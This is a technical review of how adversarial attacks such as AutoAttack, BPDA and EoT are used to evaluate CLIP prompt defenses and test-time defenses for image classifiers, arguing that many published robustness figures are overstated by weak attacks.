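### The ratio loss and CLIP's temperature

Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, the scores that enter the softmax. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but it pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1. CLIP does this when it divides its cosine similarities by the temperature τ = 0.01.

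The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale:

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive when another class has the highest logit. Any factor common to all the logits cancels between the numerator and denominator.

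Suppose the correct class has a cosine of 0.30 and two rivals have 0.20 and 0.18:

| | τ = 0.01 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 30, 20, 18 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.18 |
| Probability of the correct class, p_y | 99.995% | 35.8% |
| Factor in the cross-entropy gradient, 1 − p_y | 0.00005 | 0.64 |
| Ratio loss | −0.83 | −0.83 |

The factor of 0.00005 usually doesn't stop the attack, because PGD and APGD use only the gradient's sign, and multiplying by a small positive number doesn't change the sign. It harms the attack when the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, because the sign of zero gives no direction.

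How soon that happens depends on the number format. In half precision (16 bits), the values just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so the 0.99995 in the example rounds to exactly 1 and the correct class drops out of the gradient. The attack still pulls the embedding toward the rival classes but no longer pushes it away from the correct one. If the correct class leads by about 0.17 in cosine, the rivals' probabilities also round to zero and the whole softmax gradient vanishes. In single precision (32 bits), this happens only when the lead is close to 1, far more than CLIP's closely spaced cosines normally allow. Small gradient values can still round to zero during backpropagation through the image encoder.

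Croce and Hein show that attacks using cross-entropy can fail almost completely on a CIFAR-10 classifier with very large logits. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. The ratio loss reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy also made PGD much more effective.

A tester can detect this in CLIP by counting exact zeros in the pixel gradient and repeating the attack in single precision. Dividing the logits is another remedy, but it changes how cross-entropy weights the other classes, so it makes sense to run the attack with and without it.

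The ratio loss has a limit of its own. It needs three classes, and the targeted version that AutoAttack uses needs four:

$$\text{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

Here t is the wrong class that the attack targets. AutoAttack targets each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. A CLIP task with two or three labels needs a different loss.

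### What the other two parts add

FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as a flat surface and moves the input toward it, trying to keep the change small. It uses gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop it. Square uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that improve its objective.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because each part fails badly somewhere. Across the 49 models, APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind the best single attack, Square up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The targeted ratio loss was never more than 12 points behind. (When no part succeeds, the standard code hands back the clean picture, which causes trouble in tests of some test-time defenses.)

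Running all four AutoAttack attacks takes time, so some papers run only the two APGD attacks. For ordinary adversarially trained models, this changes the measured robustness little. On the 15 most robust CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, robust accuracy under the full set was at most 0.3 points lower than under APGD with the targeted ratio loss alone.

The loss is greatest where the gradients mislead. One defense replaced the network's usual activations with a rule that keeps only the largest ones, which makes its output jump:

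| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| As reported in the defense's own paper | 52.40% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD with the targeted ratio loss | 32.34% |
| FAB | 79.28%, the same as on clean images |
| Square | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square alone cut accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. An evaluator who ran only AutoAttack's APGD attacks would have seen no sign of this drop.

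In a paper, "APGD-DLR" may refer to the untargeted version of the attack, which is weaker than the targeted one on most models with many classes. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. Readers therefore need to check which of AutoAttack's attacks were run, and in which version, before treating a figure as an AutoAttack result.

### PMG-AFT: when PGD barely works

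*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains an early comparison of PGD with the standard AutoAttack on CLIP. Its method, PMG-AFT, retrains the image encoder and isn't a prompt defense, but the comparison shows how much CLIP's measured accuracy depends on the attack.

They trained a ViT-B/32 model on adversarial pictures from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The training loss rewards correct labels on those pictures. It also keeps the predictions close to the original CLIP's predictions on the same pictures and to the model's own predictions on the clean ones. They then attacked the model on 16 datasets at 1/255. The averages were:

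| Model | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 17.38% | 1.74% | 15.64 points |
| CLIP retrained with TeCoA | 26.96% | 10.33% | 16.63 points |
| PMG-AFT | 31.95% | 17.91% | 14.04 points |

The three models rank in the same order under the stronger test. PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA grows from 4.99 to 7.58 points, even though its own accuracy falls by almost half.

The 17.38% for plain CLIP suggests that the PGD attack was weak. On STL-10, a set of images of ten kinds of object, PGD cut accuracy only from 97.46% to 67.77%, while AutoAttack cut it to 13.47%. On PCAM, a set of tissue images with two labels, PGD cut accuracy from 53.40% to 51.61%, while AutoAttack cut it to 0.16%.

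*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures for undefended CLIP under 10 steps of PGD at the same 1/255. It reports 1.04% on Pets and 2.98% on DTD, while Wang and colleagues report 8.98% and 18.75%, respectively.

One possible cause is the update rule. Wang and colleagues' published formula adds the raw gradient to the image, not its sign. If their code did the same, the temperature would matter a great deal, because a factor of 0.00005 would shrink every step. Papers often simplify formulas, so confirming this would require checking their code.

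The rankings on single datasets are less reliable than the averages. The CIFAR-10 scores under attack are all multiples of 1/512, which suggests that the attacks ran on only 512 images. On that dataset, plain CLIP beats TeCoA under PGD (42.18% to 40.82%) but loses under AutoAttack (8.98% to 9.96%). If the sample was 512 images, the gap is seven images under PGD and five under AutoAttack.

### FAP: a prompt defense under both attacks

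FAP, introduced in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024), inserts two learned vectors at each of the first nine layers of both encoders and leaves CLIP's ordinary weights frozen. It computes the text vectors from the image vectors. Zhou, Lin and colleagues train with two steps of PGD at 1/255 and test with 100 steps, and the test attack uses the deployed vectors in both encoders.

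The training loss rewards correct labels on clean images and penalizes differences between the clean and adversarial predictions. It multiplies that penalty by a term that grows when the clean and adversarial image embeddings are similar, so training pushes the two embeddings apart.

Zhou and colleagues added the third ingredient because, without it, some adversarial embeddings stayed very close to the clean ones. They explain this as a shortcut in which the model lowers its loss by making the training attack produce tiny perturbations. They also found that if the image vectors depended on the text vectors instead of the reverse, the penalty on adversarial images could fall to zero early in training while the loss on clean images stayed high. A model can thus learn to weaken the attack it trains against, and testing it with a similar attack might not reveal this.

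After training on 16 images from each ImageNet class, FAP averaged 48.18% clean accuracy and 25.06% accuracy under PGD on other datasets. A defense that learns vectors only on the image side needed all of ImageNet to reach 25.21% under PGD. Its training took 49.9 days on one graphics card, compared with 0.71 days for FAP.

Liu and colleagues later ran the two APGD parts on FAP, three similar defenses and their own method, CLBP. AdvVP learns vectors only for images. AdvVLP learns separate vectors for each encoder, and AdvMaPLe computes its image vectors from its text vectors. All five defenses trained at 1/255:

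| Defense | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | APGD, 1/255 | APGD, 2/255 | APGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pets* | | | | | |
| AdvVP | 78.00% | 22.95% | 17.32% | 3.98% | 0.34% |
| AdvVLP | 79.18% | 42.19% | 26.40% | 19.13% | 9.26% |
| AdvMaPLe | 78.00% | 43.58% | 26.24% | 19.00% | 9.48% |
| FAP | 80.02% | 43.85% | 30.19% | 22.82% | 12.27% |
| CLBP | 85.04% | 81.68% | 78.60% | 75.20% | 68.93% |
| *DTD* | | | | | |
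| AdvVP | 32.74% | 15.31% | 8.62% | 5.62% | 2.07% |
| AdvVLP | 32.57% | 19.50% | 13.62% | 12.50% | 10.02% |
| AdvMaPLe | 28.31% | 16.49% | 13.34% | 11.89% | 9.47% |
| FAP | 30.56% | 16.49% | 14.29% | 12.87% | 10.47% |
| CLBP | 44.86% | 38.95% | 38.95% | 36.41% | 31.86% |

(The caption of the APGD results says that the models had trained on 16 pictures per class of each dataset. Their clean accuracies match the models trained on ImageNet instead, so the PGD column comes from those.)

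On Pets, robust accuracy is 13.66 points lower under APGD than under PGD for FAP and 17.34 points lower for AdvMaPLe, so FAP's lead grows from 0.27 to 3.95 points. On DTD, AdvVLP leads FAP by 3.01 points under PGD but trails it by 0.67 under APGD. CLBP stays far ahead throughout, but its figures need further scrutiny.

### Closed-loop bidirectional prompting

CLBP adjusts the vectors for both encoders to suit each image:

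1. It starts from class vectors made with a hand-written phrase.
2. A small network turns these into learned vectors for the image encoder, which then produces an image embedding.
3. A second small network uses the embedding to shift the text prompt, which gives new class vectors.
4. The new class vectors produce new image vectors and a final embedding.
5. CLBP does this for 32 random views of the picture and averages their logits, giving more weight to views whose embeddings agree.

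Liu and colleagues state that their attacker can access every component and differentiate through the whole procedure. They also prove a bound on how much repeating the loop can amplify a perturbation. The bound depends on how sensitive the image encoder is to pixel changes, and they give no value for that sensitivity, so the proof doesn't guarantee any level of robust accuracy.

#### Signs of a weak attack

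Oddly, the table lists the same score for CLBP on DTD, 38.95%, under 10-step PGD and under the two APGD parts of AutoAttack. Either the stronger attack did not lower the score any further, or one figure was copied from the other by mistake.

A further experiment suggests that the random views weaken attacks that use only one gradient per step. Liu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, drawing new views at every step. Accuracy on DTD was 34.28% when the attack used one gradient per step and 28.72% when it averaged four. This averaging, called expectation over transformation (EoT), estimates the direction that works across many random draws.

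The averaged attack at 1/255 reduced accuracy to 28.72%, lower than the 31.86% left by APGD at 4/255. The matching training setup suggests that both tests used the same model. If so, APGD missed successful perturbations well inside its budget, and true robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 28.72%, because it can't rise as the budget grows.

Scores with different numbers of views support the same explanation. On DTD at 4/255, a version of CLBP trained on 16 images per class scored 10.26% under PGD with one view, 19.44% with two and 47.21% with four. Using more than four made almost no difference. Most of the measured robustness in this test therefore comes from combining random views, and an attack that handles the randomness badly will overstate that robustness.

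Restarting PGD to give eight runs instead of one also cut accuracy at 1/255 from 85.2% to 54.9% on Pets and from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD. Part of this drop may come from giving the defense more chances to draw unlucky views, but a single run was still clearly far from the worst case.

#### Does the ranking survive?

Liu and colleagues conclude from the averaged attack that CLBP's gain isn't an artifact of obfuscated gradients, because CLBP still beats R-TPT. A comparison with FAP is less favorable. The figures below are for models trained on 16 pictures per class and attacked at 1/255:

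| Defense and attack | DTD | Caltech101 (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| CLBP, ordinary PGD | 57.57% | 92.01% |
| CLBP, new views at each step, one gradient | 22.93% | 68.64% |
| CLBP, new views at each step, four gradients averaged | 19.28% | 60.37% |
| FAP, ordinary PGD | 31.33% | 67.33% |
| AdvMaPLe, ordinary PGD | 32.17% | 68.63% |

FAP and AdvMaPLe don't use random views, so averaging would not change the attack on them. Against attacks suited to each defense, CLBP falls from a wide lead to last place in this table. All runs took 100 steps. Liu and colleagues don't explain why accuracy on DTD drops by almost 35 points before any averaging, and without an explanation the ordinary PGD figures for CLBP are hard to rely on.

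The new ranking isn't final either, because a full AutoAttack would probably lower FAP's and AdvMaPLe's scores, and a better attack on the random views could lower CLBP's further. The results do show that the choice of attack can reverse a ranking as well as lower every score in it.

Croce and Hein describe how to adapt AutoAttack to a randomized defense. They average 20 gradients at every APGD step and use the untargeted losses. They leave out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can restore the correct label. Cross-entropy did slightly better than the ratio loss on the randomized models they tested. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the label has changed, so a new draw is less likely to change the label back.

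Square also needs to be changed so that it accepts a proposal only if the loss improves on average over 20 runs of the model, and makes 1,000 proposals instead of 5,000. CLBP takes 0.227 seconds per prediction with 32 views, so Square alone would need about 76 minutes per image. With eight views, which give nearly the same measured accuracy, each prediction takes 0.092 seconds and the search takes about half an hour. A tester could start with a few dozen images.

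### Choosing the budgets

A robustness figure should be reported with the perturbation budgets used in training and testing. FAP and CLBP were trained at 1/255 and tested at up to 4/255, so the later columns of the table above show how each model performs, without retraining, against perturbations larger than those it was trained on.

Wang and colleagues also report results at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, but they retrained the model at each budget. A curve through those points shows how the training method performs across budgets. It doesn't show how quickly any one model fails as the budget grows, which requires testing the same model at every budget. Both kinds of plot are useful, as long as each is labeled as one or the other.

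For a single model, the curve should start with clean accuracy at ε = 0 and include the training budget. Doubling works well for the other points, from 1/255 through 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 to 64/255, with a final point at 127.5/255. Results at small budgets measure the defense's robustness, while those at large budgets, where a person might not recognize the picture either, mainly test whether the attack works.

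An image broken at 2/255 should count as broken at every larger budget, because the same perturbation is still allowed. The search at a larger budget can also start from the best perturbation found at a smaller one. If measured robust accuracy rises with the budget when these results are not carried over, the attack is missing perturbations.

In the results from Liu and colleagues, AdvVP's accuracy on Pets drops as expected when the perturbation budget grows, from 17.32% to 3.98% and then 0.34%. FAP's accuracy on DTD falls only from 14.29% to 10.47% over a fourfold increase in budget. This may be real robustness on a few easy textures, or the attack's search may have stalled. CLBP still has 68.93% accuracy on Pets at 4/255. None of these tests used a larger budget, so the curves aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

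### The grey image test

At ε = 127.5/255 the answer is known in advance. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and this budget equals 0.5. Every value lies within 0.5 of the middle, so an attacker can always choose

$$\delta=\tfrac12-x,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\tfrac12,\qquad x+\delta=\tfrac12$$

Every test picture becomes the same uniform grey. A deterministic defense then has to give all of them the same label, whatever it does with prompts, views or thresholds, because it receives the same input each time. It can be right only for the pictures that belong to that class:

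$$R(127.5/255)\le\max_c\frac{n_c}{n}$$

Here n_c is the number of test pictures in class c. With C equally common classes, the limit is 1/C, or chance, which is 2.1% for DTD's 47 classes and about 2.7% for the 37 breeds in Pets. A defense that draws random views may give different labels to the same grey picture, but its expected accuracy has the same limit.

If an evaluation reports 40% accuracy on DTD at this budget, that accuracy is due to a weak attack rather than the defense, because the attack missed perturbations that anyone can write down without computing a gradient. A good attack should push accuracy below chance and close to zero, since it can steer each image toward a wrong class instead of only erasing its content.

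Saving the images before classifying them can spoil the test, because pixels stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 cannot hold the value 127.5. A tester who does this needs a budget of 128/255 and a grey of 127 or 128.

The same idea gives a simple attack for smaller budgets. Moving every pixel part of the way toward grey,

$$x'=x+2\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12-x\right)$$

never changes a value by more than ε. At 64/255 it removes about half of the picture's contrast. Adding these faded pictures to the set of attacks takes one prediction per image and catches cases where a long gradient search has done worse than fading the picture.

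An attack that reduces accuracy to chance at 127.5/255 may still be weak at 4/255, because erasing an image is much easier than finding a small perturbation that changes its label. But if accuracy stays well above chance at 127.5/255, the tester has to fix the attack before using its results at any smaller budget.

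## What broke earlier test-time defenses for image classifiers

R-TPT, TAPT and CLBP all compute part of the defense after the image arrives. Researchers tried this on ordinary image classifiers years before they tried it on CLIP. When others attacked those earlier defenses with full knowledge of how they worked, measured accuracy nearly always fell below the published figure, sometimes almost to zero. The attacks relied largely on two techniques, one for handling steps without a usable gradient and one for handling randomness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used both in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Of the seven defenses that obfuscated gradients, they broke six completely and one partially.

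### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Suppose a defense passes the image x through a step h, such as JPEG compression, and then classifies the result with a network F. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to x, but h may jump or stay flat, which makes its derivative useless. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs h unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass it uses the derivative of a smooth function g that resembles h:

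$$\nabla_x L\big(F(h(x)),y\big)\approx J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(F(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=h(x)}$$

J_g is the matrix of g's partial derivatives. Many defenses that clean an image return something close to the original, so g can be the identity function. J_g is then the identity matrix, and the attacker uses the undefended network's gradient, computed at the cleaned image.

A hypothetical defense might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A value of 0.56 becomes 0.6, and the classifier would err at 0.5. Rounding has zero slope at 0.56, so PGD has no gradient to follow. BPDA instead applies the classifier's gradient at 0.6, which points downward, to the unrounded value. Two steps of 0.01 lower that value to 0.54, which rounds to 0.5 and causes the error.

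The attack usually needs more steps with the approximate gradient than with an exact one. Athalye and colleagues found that using g in the forward pass as well, though simpler, made the attack far weaker or useless.

### Averaging over random draws

Expectation over transformation (EoT) is the gradient averaging that lowered CLBP's accuracy on DTD. An attacker may know how a randomized defense makes its choices but can't know the next draw, so the attack has to work on average. EoT estimates the average gradient from n runs with independent draws r₁, …, r_n:

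$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so noise can easily make it move a pixel the wrong way. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in 60% of random draws and −1 in the rest, an attack that uses one draw per step moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging 20 draws per step reduces this to about 13%, and in another 12% of steps the draws cancel out.

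By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive attack by their own designers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 of them and lowered the claimed robustness of every one with techniques that already existed. The table gives three results from Athalye and colleagues and two from Tramèr and colleagues, all at about 8/255:

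| Defense | What it does to the image | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack | What the new attack added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Random resizing and padding | changes its size and position | 32.8% | 0.0% | EoT |
| PixelDefend | moves it toward what a generative model finds likely | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
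| ME-Net | deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 35% | 15% | EoT, on top of BPDA |
| Mixup Inference | blends it with other pictures and averages the predictions | about 57% | 43.9% | gradients through the blending |

The original evaluations of the last two defenses already used adaptive attacks, but those attacks handled randomness badly. ME-Net's evaluation used BPDA with several restarts, but each step relied on one random draw. Averaging 40 gradients per step cut accuracy by 20 points. Mixup Inference's evaluation ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, which doesn't help if each attack failed because of noisy gradients. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the whole blending procedure at every step, which reduced accuracy to nearly the underlying model's 42.5%.

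They concluded that no fixed attack procedure can replace an attack designed for the particular defense. They also found that adding a defense can make a network less robust. The robust accuracy of ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32% in their test, while the same network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

Simple image transformations still fail in the same way. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on pictures of web-shop pages meant for AI agents. An attack using BPDA cut accuracy with JPEG compression from 40.0% to 8.3%. An attack that averaged over only two noise draws per step cut accuracy with added random noise from 39.6% to 12.1%. The accuracy that random noise restored to CLIP in Malik and colleagues' unaware test may be just as fragile.

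### Nine defenses that optimize at test time

The closest precedent for test-time prompt tuning is a set of defenses that run an optimizer on every test image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). They distinguish input purification, which optimizes the image before classification, from model adaptation, which optimizes the network's parameters or internal activations. Test-time prompt tuning is a form of model adaptation. Of the nine defenses, only SODEF and closed-loop control also adapt the model, and the other seven change the image.

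All results are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 8/255 except for closed-loop control. The names in brackets are those of each defense's first author.

| Defense | What it does at test time | Reported | Re-measured | Underlying model | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (Kang) | moves the image's features toward stable points of a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | APGD images from the underlying model |
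| Closed-loop control (Chen) | corrects the activations layer by layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | APGD with BPDA |
| Hedge Defense (Wu) | raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | transferred images; APGD with BPDA and EoT |
| Anti-adversary (Alfarra) | raises confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | RayS |
| SOAP (Shi) | lowers a loss that needs no label | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | APGD with BPDA |
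| Manifold transformation (Qian) | changes the image with the help of a second network | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | APGD |
| AID-Purifier (Hwang) | lowers a second network's estimate that the image is adversarial | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | APGD with BPDA |
| Reverse attack (Mao) | restores the agreement between altered copies of the image | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | APGD with EoT |
| Score-based purification (Yoon) | adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | APGD with EoT |

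(The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from a reproduction; its designers had claimed 50%. For the reverse attack, Croce and colleagues changed the batch size to save computation.)

The reported robustness figures were 4.7 to 52.5 points too high. The defenses' effect depended on the underlying model. Five protected models that were already robust, with at least 49.3% accuracy under attack. None of the five improved that accuracy, and SODEF, Hedge Defense, AID-Purifier and the reverse attack lowered it by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The other four protected models whose accuracy under attack was at or near zero. Three of these defenses raised it by less than 6 points, and score-based purification raised it by 33.7.

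A reader who sees only the reported column can't tell these cases apart. Hedge Defense's claimed 65.7% is close to its re-measured 61.0%, so the original test was fairly accurate. But the underlying model reaches 63.0% without the defense, so nearly all of the robustness came from adversarial training, and the defense lowered it slightly.

A defense can weaken a model because an attacker can use its correction to change the image further. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε and the defense then changes it by up to η, the network can receive an image whose pixels differ from the original by up to ε + η. An attacker who can predict the correction may choose a perturbation that makes the defense turn a correctly classified image into a misclassified one.

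Both accuracies in such a comparison are upper bounds, so the underlying model's true accuracy could also be lower. This matters less for ordinary adversarially trained models, because stronger attacks have usually changed their AutoAttack results very little. Even so, a 1.0-point loss is too small to prove much, while AID-Purifier's 5.5-point loss is harder to dismiss.

### Anti-adversary: more confidence, same labels

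*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) adds a layer in front of the classifier that runs PGD in reverse. It takes the label ŷ that the model currently predicts and changes the image to lower the loss for that label:

$$\gamma_{k+1}=\gamma_k-\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\gamma}L(f(x+\gamma_k),\hat y)\big)$$

The network then classifies x + γ_K. The layer doesn't know the correct label, so it reinforces wrong predictions as readily as right ones. In an invented case with two classes, let the margin be the correct class's logit minus the other's, and suppose the layer strengthens the current prediction by 2:

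| Image | Margin before | Correct class's probability | Margin after | Correct class's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside the correct class | 0.3 | 57% | 2.3 | 91% |
| Just outside it | −0.3 | 43% | −2.3 | 9% |

The label stays the same in both rows, so the decision boundary hasn't moved and an attacker needs just as large a perturbation as before. The defense changes the information that reaches an attacker who follows scores or gradients. Near the boundary, the model looks confident until the label flips. According to the designers' own analysis, the score-based attack SimBA fails when the layer takes larger steps than the attacker does.

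RayS avoids the problem because it uses only the returned label. Under RayS, the model had 66.6% accuracy both with and without the layer, so the 12.6-point gain in the original report arose because the altered scores made the attacks in that report less effective.

Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense have since become baselines for CLIP. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), which introduced the counterattack defense TTC, notes that adaptive attacks can circumvent test-time defenses. It adapts both earlier methods for comparison. Its version of Anti-adversary raises the cosine similarity between the image and the class description that already fits it best.

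*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports that Anti-adversary raises CLIP's accuracy under attack from 1.1% to 78.5% on CIFAR-10. A layer that only reinforces CLIP's current label can't correct its predictions on images that already fool it. Clean accuracy also drops from 93.4% to 89.3%, so this version does change some labels. The layer may disrupt transferred perturbations as random noise does, or an attack on the defended model may have stalled. A label-only attack on the defended CLIP would show how much of the 78.5% is real robustness.

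### Closed-loop control: hard to differentiate

Closed-loop control treats the network's layers as stages of a process and solves a control problem to keep the activations close to those of clean images. Its designers considered the procedure too hard to differentiate, so their attacks didn't compute gradients through it. Croce and colleagues ran the procedure in the forward pass and used an approximate gradient in the backward pass. Accuracy fell from 34.5% to 5.6%.

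This argument had failed before. PixelDefend's designers dismissed attacks through the whole defense because of the computation required and the vanishing gradients, but BPDA reduced the defense's accuracy to 9%. The designers of random resizing called a stronger attack on their defense "computationally impossible", but EoT reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues add that a defense that takes ten times as long to attack as another is no more robust if attacks succeed just as often.

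BPDA is a fallback, however, and a poor approximation can itself make a defense look strong. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, studied defenses that clean an image through many small random steps. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. Storing every intermediate calculation for an exact gradient takes too much memory, so earlier tests approximated it. Du and colleagues used checkpointing instead:

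1. Run the defense forward, saving only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Start from the last step, repeat its calculation from the saved image and compute the gradient through that step alone.
3. Discard the calculation, multiply the gradient into the running total and go back one step.

The attack keeps the network calculations for only one step in memory at a time, however long the procedure is, but it takes more computing time. DiffPure's originally reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 70.64%. An attack using exact gradients, averaged over 20 draws per attack step, reduced it to 42.75%.

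The same study found an error in the opposite direction. If an evaluator stops an attack as soon as one random draw gives a wrong label, the attack looks stronger than it is, because the next draw may give the right label. One earlier attack had a published result of 46.88% against the diffusion defense. When Du and colleagues rechecked that attack's images with 50 draws each, the defense labeled 61.57% of them correctly. Evaluators should save the final images and classify them again with fresh draws.

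### SODEF: when AutoAttack returns the clean picture

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when all its attacks fail. An evaluator who runs it on the underlying model and then tests the defended model on the output may therefore be using many unaltered images.

SODEF scored 60.9% on AutoAttack's default output but 52.2% on transferred perturbed images. The underlying model withstands the attack on about 539 of every 1,000 test images. The default code passes the clean versions of these to SODEF, which presumably labels nearly all of them correctly. If SODEF also labels 70 of the other 461 correctly, the total is 609, or 60.9%.

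If a test set uses clean pictures for the images that survived an attack on the underlying model, a defense can hardly score below that model, even if it reduces robustness. The defense classifies almost all of those clean pictures correctly, and it gains more whenever a perturbation that fooled the underlying model doesn't transfer. Including the failed perturbations is useful because some of them stop just short of the underlying model's decision boundary but cross the defended model's. They revealed SODEF's loss of 1.7 points.

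To avoid this fault, the attack should return the perturbed image with the highest loss, whether or not the label changed. It should do the same for images that the underlying model mislabels without any attack. If the code skips those images, a defense that only improves clean accuracy appears to improve robustness.

AutoAttack almost always succeeds against ordinary CLIP, so few clean images enter the transferred test this way. The risk is greater for defenses built on a hardened image encoder such as TeCoA, because AutoAttack fails on more images and each of those would enter the test unaltered.

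### A procedure for test-time defenses

Croce and colleagues found no single attack that worked on all nine defenses. Their recommendations amount to the following procedure:

1. Measure the underlying model with AutoAttack. The defense has to beat this figure, and any improvement has to justify the longer time per prediction, which in the nine cases ranged from a small multiple to orders of magnitude.
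2. Transfer the attack's highest-loss images to the defended model.
3. Attack the complete defense with APGD, using many iterations, several losses and several restarts. Modern software can differentiate through most optimization loops.
4. Use BPDA for any step without a usable derivative, starting with the identity function and trying a closer approximation if that fails. Use EoT for random steps.
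5. Run one black-box attack that uses scores and another that uses only labels.
6. Treat AutoAttack's result on the defended model as a baseline, because its designers built it for models that don't change at test time.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which this happened, and evaluates its own defense with 200 steps of PGD and 20 gradients per step.

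Transferred and black-box attacks apply directly to test-time prompt tuning because they need only the input images and the output scores or labels. A label-only attack also shows whether prompt tuning has moved the decision boundary or only changed CLIP's confidence, which is a reasonable suspicion about any method that tunes prompts to make predictions more certain. But the attack is slow. At R-TPT's 0.58 seconds per prediction, 10,000 queries take more than an hour and a half per image. Random views slow the attack further, because one lucky or unlucky draw can mislead the search. Tramèr and colleagues noted that the black-box attacks in ME-Net's original evaluation do poorly against randomized defenses.

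BPDA with the identity function works on a purifier because the purifier's output is an image similar to its input. It can't be applied to prompt tuning, which outputs a prompt. The simplest substitute is to rerun the tuning at every attack step and treat the resulting prompt as a constant in the backward pass, but the gradient then omits how the attacker's changes to the image affect the prompt. If the tuning takes many steps, checkpointing can reduce the memory needed to compute the full gradient to a manageable amount.

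### Are test-time defenses still promising?

Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but still regard adaptive test-time defenses as a promising line of research. An adaptive defense can leave clean images mostly alone and respond to the specific attack it faces, whereas a fixed defense has to treat all images alike. Adapting at test time had already helped classifiers cope with natural changes in their data, such as a different kind of image.

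Purification with generative models is the best evidence for this view. Yoon's defense raised a model's robustness from zero to 33.7%, and DiffPure kept 42.75% under exact gradients. Both figures are below the 49.3% to 66.6% of the five robust underlying models in the table, which need no extra work at test time. Lee and Kim (2023) took a similar position in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They questioned whether attacks designed for adversarially trained models are the right test for purification, proposed new evaluation guidelines and used their findings to build a more robust purifier.

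Whether a given result counts as a success for a CLIP defense depends on how robust the encoder was to begin with. Ordinary CLIP has almost no robustness at 4/255, so a prompt-tuning defense that kept even 20% accuracy under a full adaptive attack would have been a real improvement. On a hardened encoder, 20% could be lower than the accuracy under attack without the defense.

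## Attacking prompts that are tuned at test time

When a defense tunes its prompt on the incoming image, a perturbation to that image can also influence the tuning. R-TPT and TAPT tune different vectors and use them differently, so an attack that works against one may fail against the other.

### How R-TPT labels an image

Sheng and colleagues start from four text-prompt vectors that spell "a photo of a". For each test image, R-TPT does the following:

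1. It builds a batch of 64 views with AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of the image.
2. It keeps the views whose predictions have the lowest entropy, meaning those on which CLIP is most certain.
3. It changes the prompt by one optimizer step that lowers the average entropy of the kept views.
4. It gives every view a reliability score, which is the average cosine similarity between the view's embedding and those of its nearest neighbors in the batch.
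5. It averages the predictions of all the views, giving reliable views more weight.

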